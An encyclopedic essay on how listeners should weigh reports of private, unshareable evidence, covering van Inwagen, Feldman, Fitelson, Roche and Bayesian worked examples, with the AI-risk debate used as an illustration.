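# Reports of Unshareable Evidence and How Listeners Should Weigh Them

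## Reasons that cannot be shared, and what a report of them says

People who disagree usually trade reasons that each side can examine and answer. Sometimes, though, one side says it cannot share its deciding reason. A doctor may feel sure of a diagnosis without knowing what in the patient's appearance prompted it, and an official may have read a file that the law forbids him to quote. Private grounds are evidence or insight that a person has but cannot, or will not, pass on to the listener. A report of private grounds is a public statement that one has them, and the listener has to decide how much weight to give it without seeing the grounds. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, discuss such cases mostly under the name of private evidence. They also come up in the argument over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

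### Van Inwagen and Lewis

In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen described his own dispute of this kind with David Lewis, one of the leading philosophers of the late twentieth century. Van Inwagen believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Lewis rejected that belief, although the two had talked and corresponded for many years and he understood every argument van Inwagen could produce. Van Inwagen thought Lewis's intelligence "truly formidable", yet he kept his belief and thought himself justified. His best guess at the reason was that he had some philosophical insight that Lewis lacked. The insight would have to be incommunicable, because he had done all he could to communicate it,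 and Lewis had followed every argument and still disagreed.

Van Inwagen held this guess tentatively. He was sure only that the question had some good answer, partly because he did not want to be unable to accept any philosophical thesis of consequence. *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a sceptical post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that his firmest conviction is that he must somehow be justified in disagreeing with a much smarter man who has understood all the same communicable evidence. The complaint has some force, since he seems to have decided first that he could keep his view and then supposed that he had an insight to justify it. But the view also struck him as undeniably true, and that impression may itself be the private evidence. In *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2020), Whitaker understands private evidence this way: it seems to someone that the evidence supports a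 claim, but they can say little more than "it seems so to me".

Whitaker also discusses van Inwagen's later doubts. Philosophers disagree about nearly everything, so van Inwagen would need a private insight in every dispute where he holds a view that other able philosophers reject. If the same quirk of his brain supplies the insight each time, he is claiming to have a better mind than all his opponents, and if a different quirk supplies it each time, he is claiming an extraordinary run of luck. Whitaker answers that a person needs to rely on private evidence only in the rare disputes where both sides have spent years exhausting the evidence they can share. He admits that this answer is not completely satisfying, because it still feels wrong to credit oneself with hidden evidence against someone one regards as an equal.

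The discussion so far concerns whether van Inwagen may keep his belief. Lewis had a different problem, because he had only the claim of an insight from a man whose ability he had reason to respect. The arguments about choice and the laws of nature are first-order evidence, which bears directly on the disputed proposition. Van Inwagen's claim to an insight is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about what evidence exists or how well someone has judged it. The philosopher Richard Feldman's principle that evidence of evidence is evidence is one attempt to connect the two.

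Lewis and van Inwagen were roughly epistemic peers, meaning that they were about equally well informed and competent on the question. Some philosophers instead define peers as people who are equally likely to be right, and Whitaker notes that the choice of definition matters for private evidence. Someone who judges that a colleague is exactly as likely to be right as he is has already allowed for any hidden evidence either of them may have, so a claim to such evidence should not change that judgment. If peers are people of similar knowledge and ability, one of them can still have evidence that the other lacks.

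A popular view, of a kind the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls conciliatory, holds that peers who discover that they disagree should move towards each other. The strictest version is the equal weight view, which Kelly (2011) describes and criticizes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. On this view, if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, neither owner should favor his own. By the same reasoning, an agnostic who gives the existence of God a probability of 0.5 and an atheist who gives it 0.1 should both move to 0.3. Kelly objects that the halfway point ignores what the evidence supports. If one person has read the evidence correctly at 0.2 and the other has badly misread it at 0.8, he finds it implausible that both should revise by the same amount. His cases stipulate that neither person has any relevant consideration that the other lacks. Someone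 who reports private grounds claims to have such a consideration, like a thermometer owner who says he has a second one at home that nobody else may look at.

### The dispute about AI, and four kinds of private grounds

Some AI researchers fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others think this is unlikely or that the fear is confused. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned of human extinction, and LeCun dismisses the warning. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an outcome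 as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. Three years is a long time in this field, so the survey is better evidence of how widely researchers disagree than of what a typical researcher thinks now.

People on both sides of this dispute sometimes say they have reasons they cannot lay out, but they can mean quite different things by this.

The speaker may be unable to put the grounds into words. Van Inwagen's examples, as Whitaker quotes them, include knowing that his wife is angry when nobody else can tell and he cannot explain how he knows, and chicken sexers, who sort chicks without being able to say how. Van Inwagen adds that mathematicians are often certain of a proposition long before they can prove it, and since proofs often do turn up, they probably had some sort of evidence beforehand. (He understood that Kurt Gödel was convinced that the continuum, the set of all real numbers,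 has the size called aleph-2. This has not been proved, and by Gödel's own earlier theorem it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory if they are consistent.) An AI researcher who has trained many models may likewise feel that a proposed safety method will fail in a more capable system but be unable to name the step at which it fails. The inability may be temporary. Bögner, Meyer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rational Peer Disagreement upon Sufficient Evidence* that van Inwagen requires only that the person cannot articulate the evidence at the moment.

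Confidential grounds are easier to understand, because the speaker could put them into words but is obliged not to. A detective who has promised an informant anonymity is in this position, as is an employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model's test results and signed an agreement not to discuss them.

Reasons can also be too dangerous to share. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to withhold results on the neutrons released when uranium splits, because he feared they would help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results anyway. Similarly, an AI researcher might expect powerful systems soon because she sees that two existing techniques would fit together neatly. If she explains her forecast, somebody may combine them.

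Finally, specialist grounds are open to everyone, but few people have the training to follow them. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, most educated people, including many mathematicians, could only take the specialists' word for it. An argument about how highly capable AI systems would pursue goals may rely on technical ideas that a legislator would need years to learn. Differences in training can also keep experts from following one another's reasons, which was one of the difficulties in the 2021 exchange between the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

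Whether grounds are private depends on the listener. Number theorists could follow Wiles's proof, but newspaper reporters could not, and a company's test results are known to the team that ran the tests but not to voters. The kinds of private grounds also overlap. A physicist in the 1930s who suspected that a nuclear weapon was possible might have had a hunch that he could not fully explain and thought unwise to publish.

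### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a researcher says, "I have strong reasons, which I cannot show you, for expecting a catastrophe from AI." She has claimed that she has reasons, that they point towards catastrophe, that they are strong, and that a particular obstacle prevents her from sharing them. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. She may have seen a disturbing test result but misjudged how much it proves, or she may say that sharing her reasons would be dangerous when the real obstacle is that they would embarrass her employer. How much of this a listener can check depends on the kind of reasons she has.

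| Kind of private grounds | Do they exist? | Which way do they point? | How strong are they? | Is the stated obstacle real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexpressible | Only indirectly, from the speaker's record on similar questions | The speaker's verdict settles it | Only from the same record | Partly: the listener can ask questions and watch the speaker try to answer |
| Confidential | In part: the listener can confirm that the speaker had access | Only through another person with access | Only through another person with access | Usually: the contract, promise or law leaves traces |
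| Dangerous | Only through someone whom the speaker lets in | Only through that person, and the answer may give the secret away | Only through that person | Hardly, without seeing the material |
| Specialist | Yes, through other specialists | Yes, through other specialists | Yes, through other specialists | Yes: others can say how much training the argument takes |

When a speaker cannot express his grounds, the least secure claim in his report is that they exist, because he may be unsure of this himself. Van Inwagen, for example, was guessing that he had such grounds. An honest person can report an insight when he has only a settled habit of thought, and questioning him will not reveal this if he cannot tell the difference himself.

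There is little doubt about which way an inexpressible insight points, since an unexplained sense that a claim is true can hardly point anywhere else. A document or a test result is different, because a second reader may interpret it differently from the first. An employee who saw one alarming test may not know about nine reassuring ones. When grounds are dangerous to share, even saying which way they point can reveal something. A participant in a 2019 debate on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, illustrated this with the Space Shuttle. The American government's economic case for it did not add up, so Soviet planners inferred a secret use and built a copy to be ready. The participant argued that if there had been such a use, the Soviets might well have found it by asking what the Americans knew.

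Listeners depend on the speaker most for the claim about strength, and Whitaker's criticism of Feldman explains why. Feldman imagines two detectives, one with evidence against a suspect called Lefty and the other with evidence against a suspect called Righty. Each learns that the other has evidence, and Feldman concludes that, if things are on a par, both should suspend judgement. Whitaker replies that neither can know that things are on a par if the evidence is really private. Each knows nothing about the quality of the other's evidence except that it convinced a competent colleague. Feldman says that each knows "about" the other's insight, which could mean either being aware that it exists or being acquainted with it, but only someone acquainted with it could compare it with her own.

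Whitaker concludes that people are usually justified in keeping their own view when an equal reports a contrary impression. His point about strength is not enough to establish this because, as he grants, a detective who cannot tell whether her colleague's evidence equals hers also cannot tell that it is weaker. The point does show that the word "strong" in such a report expresses the speaker's own assessment, which the listener cannot repeat.

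Listeners can easily check whether grounds are really confidential, but it is very hard to check whether they are really too dangerous to share. Another participant in the 2019 debate gave the example of an invented researcher, Alice, who believes a subject is too dangerous to discuss. Understanding her argument may require understanding the subject, in which case she can share neither the information nor her reason for withholding it. An opponent thought this excuse far too convenient, because Alice can nearly always use historical or hypothetical cases to argue in general terms that information of a certain type does harm, or show the material to a third person whom both sides trust. The opponent's argument is stronger in most situations. Few secrets are so dangerous that even an abstract account of the danger would do harm, so a listener may reasonably ask for that account first.

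Specialist grounds seem to put the listener in the best position, because other specialists can check them. Referees found a serious gap in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles announced in 1993, and he repaired it the following year with Richard Taylor. People who could not follow any of the argument still learned, correctly, that it had a gap and later that the gap had been fixed. This kind of checking requires trained people who can count as trained without agreeing with the speaker. If an AI researcher counts as properly trained only those who have come to share her conclusion, their agreement adds nothing to her own word.

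### Opinion, argument and testimony

Reports of private grounds are easy to confuse with other things people say in disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes a brother and sister who differ over where the piano stood in their childhood home. He thinks it was in the main living area, and she thinks it was in the small den. If she says only that it was in the den, she has stated a bare opinion, and he will assume it rests on an old memory much like his own. If she says that no wall in the living area was long enough for a piano, she has given an argument, which he can test against the floor plan without trusting her.

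She might also say that she remembers practising in the den while their father watched television next door. This is ordinary testimony. She cannot give him the memory itself, but she has told him what it contains, and he can judge how far to rely on a memory of that sort. Van Inwagen makes the same distinction when he remarks that private experiences and memories are not necessarily incommunicable. He contrasts incommunicable insight with the kind of evidence used in courtrooms and laboratories, such as photographs, meter readings and transcripts of sworn statements. He counts arguments as evidence of this kind, since anyone can read them.

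Now suppose she says, "I have a conclusive reason, but I promised Mother not to tell you." This is a report of private grounds. Her brother learns that her opinion rests on something outside their shared memories, which he could not have learned from the opinion alone. But he doesn't learn what it is, so he cannot weigh it as he could have weighed her testimony about practising. A researcher who says she cannot explain why she expects a catastrophe puts her listeners in the same position, except that they usually know her much less well than the brother knows his sister.

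### Stating the withheld share

A speaker can make such a report more informative without giving up the secret. The 2019 debate was about AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach human abilities, and it began with an accusation that secret reasons for expecting advanced AI soon were a scam. One participant accepted that publishing certain technical arguments for short timelines would have clear downsides, but suggested that a forecaster could still publish the probabilities she assigns to different dates and say that some percentage of her reasons, Z, consists of technical views she will not share. She would set out the remaining (100 − Z) per cent in full, covering base rates (how often comparable things have happened) and similar general considerations. In the same discussion, the participant who brought up the Space Shuttle had worried, about reasons for secrecy in particular,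 that someone who has five reasons and states three leaves a picture that looks complete when it is not. Stating Z partly addresses that worry, because listeners learn that something is missing and roughly how much.

The percentage of a forecast said to rest on withheld reasons is ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance to human-level AI within ten years and says that half of this rests on withheld reasons. She may mean that 40 is the average of two estimates, so that if her public reasons alone support 10 per cent, her private ones support 70. Or she may mean that the private reasons account for half of her shift from some starting estimate, in which case the listener also needs to know that estimate.

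Two probabilities would be clearer than a probability and a share. Suppose she says she would give 10 per cent on the public reasons alone and gives 40 per cent on everything she knows. In odds, 10 per cent is 1 to 9 and 40 per cent is 2 to 3, which is six times as high. She is therefore claiming that her private grounds have a likelihood ratio of 6, meaning that, given the public reasons, they are six times as probable if human-level AI arrives within ten years as if it does not. A listener need not accept the six, but can compare it with what other forecasters claim and ask someone with the same access whether it is reasonable. Someone who is bluffing could give the same number, so the disclosure is most useful when the listener already has some reason to think the grounds exist.

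## Why a report of private grounds is itself evidence

A listener who cannot see the grounds still knows that somebody reported them, and that alone can be a reason to change his mind. Richard Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), describes two people, Early and Late, who hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of no rain. In the morning they disagree, and Late can remove the disagreement by repeating what he heard. Suppose instead that he will only say, "I heard something later that makes me expect a dry day, but I can't tell you what it was." Early should still be less sure of rain than he was, for these reasons:

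1. Late is more likely to say this when he has good grounds than when he has none, so his report makes it more probable that good grounds exist.
2. Good grounds for expecting a dry day turn up more often before dry days than before wet ones, so if they exist, a dry day is more probable.
3. Therefore Late's report makes a dry day more probable.

Late's report makes it more probable that he has good grounds only if what he says depends on what he has heard. If he says the same thing every morning, Early learns nothing from it. Good grounds make a dry day more probable almost by definition, since nobody would call them good otherwise. Philosophers have attacked the step from these two premises to the conclusion that the report makes a dry day more probable, though it looks like the safest part of the argument.

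People often rely on reports of evidence they haven't assessed themselves. Anna-Maria Eder and Peter Brössel, in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence* (2019), mention the partner who looks in the fridge and says there is no milk, and the physician whose advice we follow after she has studied an X-ray that we could not read. Eyal Tal and Juan Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* (2017), imagine that all the researchers working on some question announce that they have found excellent evidence for one answer, then die before telling anyone what it was. We would still have good reason to favor that answer, even though nobody alive has the evidence.

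### Feldman's principle

Feldman was writing about a university course in which theists and atheists had heard one another's arguments and agreed that reasonable people could differ. One defense of their attitude is that people never share all their evidence. The theist may have had religious experiences she cannot convey, or she may have a strong sense that the arguments, taken together, favor her side, while the atheist has the opposite sense. Perhaps each is justified by evidence the other lacks.

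Feldman rejects this defense by comparing insight with ordinary sight. Two honest people with equally good eyes look out of a window at a college lawn. One seems to see the dean standing there, and the other sees nobody. Each person's belief is reasonable until they talk to each other. After that, Feldman says, both should suspend judgment, because something odd is going on and neither has any reason to think that the other is the one at fault.

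Feldman treats the rival insights in the same way. The theist knows that the atheist has an insight and that insights carry some evidential force, so each of them now has evidence against their own view. Feldman's slogan is "evidence of evidence is evidence", or, more carefully, "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P". If the theist went on believing as before without some reason to think that the atheist's insight is the defective one, she would be favoring her own insight merely because it occurred in her.

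This argument combines two ideas, that a person should treat rival insights even-handedly and that she should take account of insights she does not have. Only the second matters to a listener with no insight of her own. If an AI researcher reports a strong sense that a safety method will fail but can't put it into words, a legislator with no comparable insight need not worry about favoring her own. She needs to know whether evidence that the researcher has evidence is itself evidence that the method will fail.

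### The card that breaks the inference

Branden Fitelson argues in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence* (2012) that evidence that there is evidence for a claim is sometimes not evidence for the claim itself. Like most writers on the subject, he assumes that one fact is evidence for another if it raises the other's probability. In his example, someone draws a card at random from a standard pack, and John knows which card it is. We learn only that the card is black.

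Learning that the card is black doubles the probability that it is the ace of spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. It is therefore more probable that John knows the card is the ace of spades, and if he knows that, the card is an ace. By Feldman's principle, learning that the card is black should then be evidence that it is an ace. But the probability of an ace is still 1/13, because the pack has four aces in 52 cards and two black aces in 26 black cards. Learning the color doubles the probability of each black ace but rules out both red ones, so the two effects cancel.

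A defender of reports might answer that a speaker with private grounds usually reveals only that he has some ground, without hinting at which one. Tal and Comesaña point out that Fitelson's example does not cover this case. Learning that the card is black makes it more probable that John has seen the ace of spades, but not that he has seen an ace. William Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off* (2014), answered this defense with a small change to the example. Suppose that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black now doubles the probability that John has some evidence for an ace, from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability of an ace is still 1/13.

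Feldman had meanwhile proposed a more cautious principle, that if a person has evidence that somebody else has evidence for a claim, then she has *some* evidence for the claim, though not necessarily the evidence she started with. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* (2015), agree that Fitelson's card does not refute this, because someone who knows that the card is black also knows that it is not the jack of hearts. That fact on its own raises the probability of an ace from 4/52 to 4/51. But this kind of support is always available. For any fact E and any claim P that we are not already certain about, E entails "either E or P", which raises the probability of P. A listener who hears a notorious liar report private grounds therefore has "some evidence" for the liar's claim in this sense. So the cautious principle is true, but it does not help a listener decide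 whom to believe.

### Screening off

Roche's paper also contains the repair. He asks what else the first fact does besides making the evidence more probable. For reports of private grounds, the condition he needs is easy to state in its simplest form: the grounds must screen off the report, so that once we know whether good grounds exist, the report makes no further difference to the claim. If that holds, the inference is valid, and a line of algebra gives the amount by which the claim gains:

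P(claim | report) − P(claim) = [P(claim | grounds) − P(claim | no grounds)] × [P(grounds | report) − P(grounds)]

Here P(claim | report) means the probability of the claim given the report, and so on. The first bracket on the right measures how much difference the grounds make to the claim, and the second measures how much the report raises the probability that they exist. If both are positive, so is their product. Suppose the claim would be 50 percentage points more probable with the grounds than without them, and the report makes the grounds 20 points more probable. The claim then gains 10 points. (How to estimate these quantities for a real speaker is a separate problem.)

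The inference doesn't need strict screening off. Roche requires only that the report not count against the claim once we know that the grounds exist, or once we know that they don't. The card example fails even this weaker condition. If we know that the card is not the ace of spades, three aces remain among 51 cards, which is about 6 per cent. If we also know that it is black, one ace remains among 25 cards, which is 4 per cent. So the color makes an ace less likely for a reason that has nothing to do with what John knows.

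Roche contrasts this with an ordinary disagreement. The head of your department wrote yesterday that a meeting would be at 4:30 tomorrow, but a trusted colleague is confident that it is at 3:30 today. You don't know why he thinks so, but he is rarely confident without good evidence, and the head may have changed the time or mistyped it. His confidence would add nothing if you knew that his evidence was good, but it would still count slightly in favor of 3:30 today if you knew that his evidence fell short, since overconfident people usually have evidence that nearly suffices. His confidence doesn't count against 3:30 in either case, so you should take that time more seriously than you did.

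Tal and Comesaña object that Roche's condition is too strong. Learning that a card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs makes an ace much more probable, because it makes the ace of spades more probable. Yet the condition fails, because if the card is not the ace of spades, it must be the jack. They prefer a principle on which evidence that there is evidence for a claim supports the claim unless it also defeats that support. The statement "There is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't" is an example of defeat. Anyone who accepts it accepts that there is evidence of rain but has no reason to believe that it rained.

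Moretti (2016), in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, argues that this proposal is false, and Roche (2018), in *Is evidence of evidence evidence?*, defends screening off and offers his own counterexample to the proposal. McCutcheon (2019), in *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, thinks both objections fail but offers another that he thinks succeeds. Philosophers who want an exact account of when evidence of evidence is evidence have reason to keep looking for one, but a listener can manage without it. A condition that guarantees the inference is useful to him even if the inference sometimes works without it, and he can apply Roche's condition by checking whether the report bears on the claim in any way other than through the grounds.

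### When a report counts against the claim

Real reports can violate the condition, probably most often because people fall back on private grounds after their public arguments have failed. For example, 100 researchers might each defend a forecast before a closed panel of experts. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is not unusual.

| What happened at the panel | Researchers | Forecasts that come true |
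|---|---|---|
| Public case held up | 50 | 40 |
| Public case failed; researcher reports private grounds and has good ones | 10 | 6 |
| Public case failed; researcher reports private grounds and has no good ones | 10 | 1 |
| Public case failed; researcher reports nothing further | 30 | 3 |

A journalist outside the room knows these general facts but not how any particular session went. Half of all the forecasts come true, so he gives each one a probability of 50 per cent. He then hears that one researcher told the panel she had reasons she could not share. This raises the probability that she has good private grounds from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. Such grounds favor a forecast, since 60 per cent of the forecasts that have them come true. But only seven of the 20 researchers who make such reports are right, so the journalist should lower his probability for her forecast to 35 per cent. As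 with the cards, both premises of the argument are true and the conclusion is false. The report is also evidence that her public case is weak, and this outweighs the chance that she has good private grounds.

A member of the panel should respond to the same words in the opposite way. She watched the public case fail and has already lowered her probability to 20 per cent, the share of failed cases whose forecasts come true anyway. Because she already knew about the failure, the report should only raise her probability, to 35 per cent. The journalist came down to the same figure. So whether a report of private grounds supports a claim depends on what the listener already knew.

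The bad news in the example comes from the order of events. If an employee whose contract forbids her to discuss test results says so at the outset, before anyone has examined her other arguments, a listener has no particular reason to infer that those arguments are weak. The inference is also weaker when a speaker mentions private grounds in addition to a good public case. It is strongest when she had every opportunity to rely on public reasons, began by doing so, and switched to private grounds when questioned.

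A report may also leave your confidence in the claim unchanged. Eder and Brössel give the example of learning that Ann has evidence that Ben will come to your party, when Ben has just phoned you to cancel. Ann's evidence may be real, but you know it is misleading. In another of their examples, you learn that Ann has evidence that Ben will come, but also that it is the same evidence you have, so you have already counted it. Someone who hears five employees of an AI company report alarming private grounds faces a version of this problem if all five saw the same test.

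### What kind of evidence it is

Eder and Brössel think much of this debate went wrong because writers treated evidence of evidence as one more fact about the world, like the color of a card. They classify it as higher-order evidence, meaning a proposition that describes, evaluates or guides somebody's epistemic state, which is roughly her evidence together with her way of reasoning from it. Under this definition, "John has evidence that the card is an ace" is evidence of evidence, but "the card is black" is not, even though it changes the odds on what John knows. A report of private grounds is clearly higher-order evidence, because it describes the speaker's evidence.

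The report can still bear on the disputed claim. Late's remark is about what Late has heard, and it also makes a dry day more probable. John Biro and Fabio Lampert deny this in *"Peer Disagreement" and Evidence of Evidence*, and their objection is more general than Fitelson's. They set the card examples aside because in an actual disagreement we learn only that the other person has some evidence, not what it is. They still reject the principle, arguing that when somebody says he has evidence, we learn only that he takes himself to have it. For example, if a respected colleague has been claiming that Lyndon Johnson was behind the assassination of John F. Kennedy, we have better reason to think him a crank than to suspect Johnson until we see his evidence.

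Biro and Lampert accept that relying on experts is generally a good policy and that a disagreement is a reason to re-examine one's own evidence. They also say that if someone claims to have evidence I lack, and I believe him and think him my equal in other respects, I should defer. But they call this believing on authority, and distinguish it from believing on evidence, which requires me to know what the evidence is and see for myself that it supports the claim. They add that good evidence for a claim is something the claim's truth would explain, whereas I hear a report because somebody made it.

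Much of this disagreement is about the word "evidence". If evidence is whatever should change a rational person's probability, then a report from someone to whom I ought to defer is evidence. The point about explanation is also weaker than it looks. The workings of a thermometer directly explain its reading, but the temperature explains it too, indirectly. Where a speaker is reliable, the truth of the claim helps to explain why she came across her grounds, and so why she reported them. Biro and Lampert are right, though, that a listener cannot assess the support for himself, so all the weight he gives to the report comes from his assessment of the speaker. The Kennedy example works because the claim is improbable and cranks often say such things. If the colleague had spent ten years in a sealed archive and had never before made a wild claim, we would hesitate longer before calling him a crank.

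A listener therefore learns several things from one report, and they may not all support the same conclusion. He may learn something about the claim. He also learns about the speaker, who may now seem better informed, less honest or less careful than he had thought. And he learns that his own evidence is incomplete, which can matter even when the probability he assigns to the claim doesn't change. If a doctor tells a patient, "I have seen a result that bears on your diagnosis, but I can't discuss it until tomorrow", the patient doesn't know whether to be more or less worried, but he would be foolish to make an irreversible decision tonight.

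How a listener should respond to a report he believes depends on how the speaker's evidence overlaps with his. Eder and Brössel distinguish a speaker who has all of the listener's evidence and more from one who has some evidence the listener lacks but lacks some that he has. In the first case, if she reasons from the evidence as he would, he can adopt her probability, since he would reach it himself if he saw what she has seen. In the second, each one's probability leaves out part of the evidence. An outside researcher who has spent years on the theory behind an AI company's unpublished tests is in the second case when he talks to an employee who has seen them, so he shouldn't discard what he knows out of respect for her access.

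### The speaker's own report, and the hearer's discount

A speaker's report of her private grounds can be evidence for a listener, but it adds nothing to her own evidence because she already has the grounds. If she counted both, she would be like someone who reads one thermometer twice and thinks she has consulted two. Few people would make this mistake openly, but it is easy to make through other people. If her colleagues grow more confident because of her report, and she then takes their confidence as independent confirmation, she counts some of her own evidence twice.

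A speaker's own report can be new evidence for her only if she has forgotten her grounds. Suppose she finds an old note in her handwriting that reads "strong reasons to expect this, cannot write them down". She is then in a listener's position with respect to her earlier self. Eder and Brössel mention forgotten evidence of this kind and suggest treating one person at different times as different people. The note can change her confidence, and she should discount it as she would a note from an equally reliable colleague.

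The same grounds normally carry less weight for the hearer than for the holder, even if the hearer trusts her greatly. The holder of a confidential document knows that it exists, but the hearer has to allow for the possibility that it doesn't, or that it is much weaker evidence than she thinks. If the report bears on the claim only through the grounds, his probability for the claim must lie between what it would be with the grounds and what it would be without them, and it reaches the higher value only if he is certain that they exist. Each retelling reduces the weight further. If an engineer tells an adviser about worrying results and the adviser tells a minister, the minister must allow for mistakes by both of them.

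Even if we were certain that someone has evidence for a claim, that alone need not make the claim more probable. Tal and Comesaña make this point by extending the card example. Suppose John has seen the card and it is the six of clubs. Then he knows that it is either an ace or the six of clubs. Four of those five cards are aces, so this fact, taken by itself, makes an ace 80 per cent probable. John knows a fact of the same form whenever the card is not an ace, and if it is an ace he has even stronger evidence. So before he says anything, we can be certain that he has true information which on its own would make the probability of an ace at least 4/5. But our probability should stay at 1/13, because in 48 of the 52 possible cases that information is misleading.

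An AI company runs many tests, and a few would probably look alarming even if its systems were harmless. An employee who says only that she has seen an alarming result may therefore be telling the truth and still be telling outsiders something they could have guessed. Unlike them, she knows which result it was, how alarming it was, and what the other tests showed. If she would have kept quiet about an ordinary bad result, her decision to speak is informative, because listeners learn that she judged this one to be out of the ordinary.

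None of this conflicts with Feldman's complaint about favoring one's own insight. The employee gives the result more weight because she can see what it is, not because it is hers. This advantage shrinks when the grounds can't be put into words. A researcher who can't explain her hunch can't inspect the reasons for it any more than her listener can, and, like van Inwagen, she may be guessing that she has any. She knows how strong the hunch feels and perhaps remembers how earlier hunches turned out. If she tells her listener both, he has most of what she has to go on, and she has little reason to be much more confident than he is.

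## How much a report should move a listener

A listener can work out how far to discount a report if he is willing to put numbers on a few guesses. Suppose he has heard the public arguments that a new kind of AI system will evade its developers' control, and gives this a probability of 10 per cent. A researcher who works on the system then tells him that she has private grounds for believing it. He needs four more probabilities, and the figures here are invented:

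- a = 0.6, the probability that she has good grounds if the claim is true
- b = 0.06, the probability that she has good grounds if the claim is false
- h = 0.8, the probability that she reports good grounds when she has them
- f, the false-report rate, which is the probability that she makes the same report when she has no good grounds

If she could show him the grounds, he would need only a and b to update his probability by Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.06, or 10, so he multiplies his odds of 1 to 9 by 10 and gets 10 to 9, a probability of 52.6 per cent.

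As things are, he has only her statement, which she might make with or without good grounds. If the claim is true, the probability that she has grounds and reports them is ah, and the probability that she has none but reports them anyway is (1 − a)f. If the claim is false, the corresponding figures are bh and (1 − b)f. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore:

[ah + (1 − a)f] / [bh + (1 − b)f]

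With f at 0.1, the numerator is 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52 and the denominator is 0.048 + 0.094 = 0.142. Her report is about 3.7 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so his probability should rise from 10 to 29 per cent. Other values of f give very different answers.

| False-report rate f | Likelihood ratio of the report | Listener's new probability | Share of such reports that have good grounds behind them |
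|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 52.6% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 8.4 | 48% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 29% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 11% |

When f is 0.8, the same as h, she would make the report as often without good grounds as with them, so he should stay at 10 per cent.

A false-report rate of 10 per cent means that researchers report a tenth of the claims for which they have no good grounds. The last column is there because people often misread this rate as the share of reports that are false. Imagine 10,000 claims like this one, of which 1,000 are true. Researchers have good grounds for 600 of the true claims and 540 of the false ones, and they report 912 of these 1,140. They also report 886 of the other 8,860 claims, so nearly half of all the reports lack good grounds.

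The false-report rate f is the probability of the report when no good grounds exist, whatever the cause. Many people count only lies, and so set f close to zero for anyone they believe to be honest. Of 100 researchers without good grounds, perhaps one would lie and nine would sincerely mistake a misread test or a habit of thought for strong evidence, which makes f 0.1. A listener who counted only the liar would move to 48 per cent when he should move to 29.

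### Limits on the weight of a report

If the report bears on the claim only by indicating whether good grounds exist, it cannot raise the listener's probability for the claim above 52.6 per cent, the figure he would reach if he knew that they existed. If he knew that they did not, his probability would fall to 4.5 per cent. With f at 0.1, the report makes these two situations almost equally probable, so he ends up about halfway between, at 29 per cent.

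For most speakers there is also a second limit. An appendix to *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) derives it for a jury that hears about a piece of evidence from a witness and cannot examine it. D'Agostini divides the probability of a fake report by the probability of a correct one and calls the result the lie factor, although he counts simple mistakes as fakes too. In the notation used here, the lie factor is f/h, which is 0.125 when f is 0.1. He shows that the likelihood ratio of testimony can exceed neither that of the evidence itself nor h/f, which is 8 in this example.

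In his worked example, one kind of box holds only white balls and the other holds one white ball and twelve black ones, so drawing a white ball favors the all-white kind with a likelihood ratio of 13. If a helper instead looks at the ball, tosses a die and reports the color, lying only if the die shows a six, the lie factor is 1/5 and hearing "white" has a likelihood ratio of only 3.82.

The second limit matters most when a speaker claims to have overwhelming grounds. Suppose nobody comes across the researcher's kind of grounds unless the claim is true, so that b is zero. Seeing them would make the listener certain, but hearing about them, with f still at 0.1, would take him only to 37 per cent. For the same reason, D'Agostini would rather have ten independent pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 each than a single piece with a ratio of ten billion, though the ten multiply to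 the same figure. A slight doubt about the witness destroys most of the value of the single piece and hardly affects the ten. He suggests that in many practical situations a lie factor of one in a hundred or one in a thousand is already very generous.

Rare grounds are also hard to report convincingly. If a is 0.06 and b is 0.006, the likelihood ratio of the grounds is still 10, but they seldom exist even when the claim is true. The same report at f = 0.1 then moves the listener only from 10 to 13 per cent, because nearly all such reports would come from people without good grounds. The speaker can do better with a report that people rarely make by mistake. If an employee gives the date of a test and names the committee that saw the result, f is lower than if she just says "I have reasons", because few people without good grounds would give those details.

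### Several speakers with one source

Suppose five researchers report private grounds for the claim, each with a false-report rate of 0.1. If the reports were independent, the listener could multiply their five likelihood ratios of about 3.7 together, giving a combined ratio of about 660 and a probability of almost 99 per cent. Models of partly reliable sources often assume this independence. In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, for example, each source reports on its own item of information and is unaffected by what the others report.

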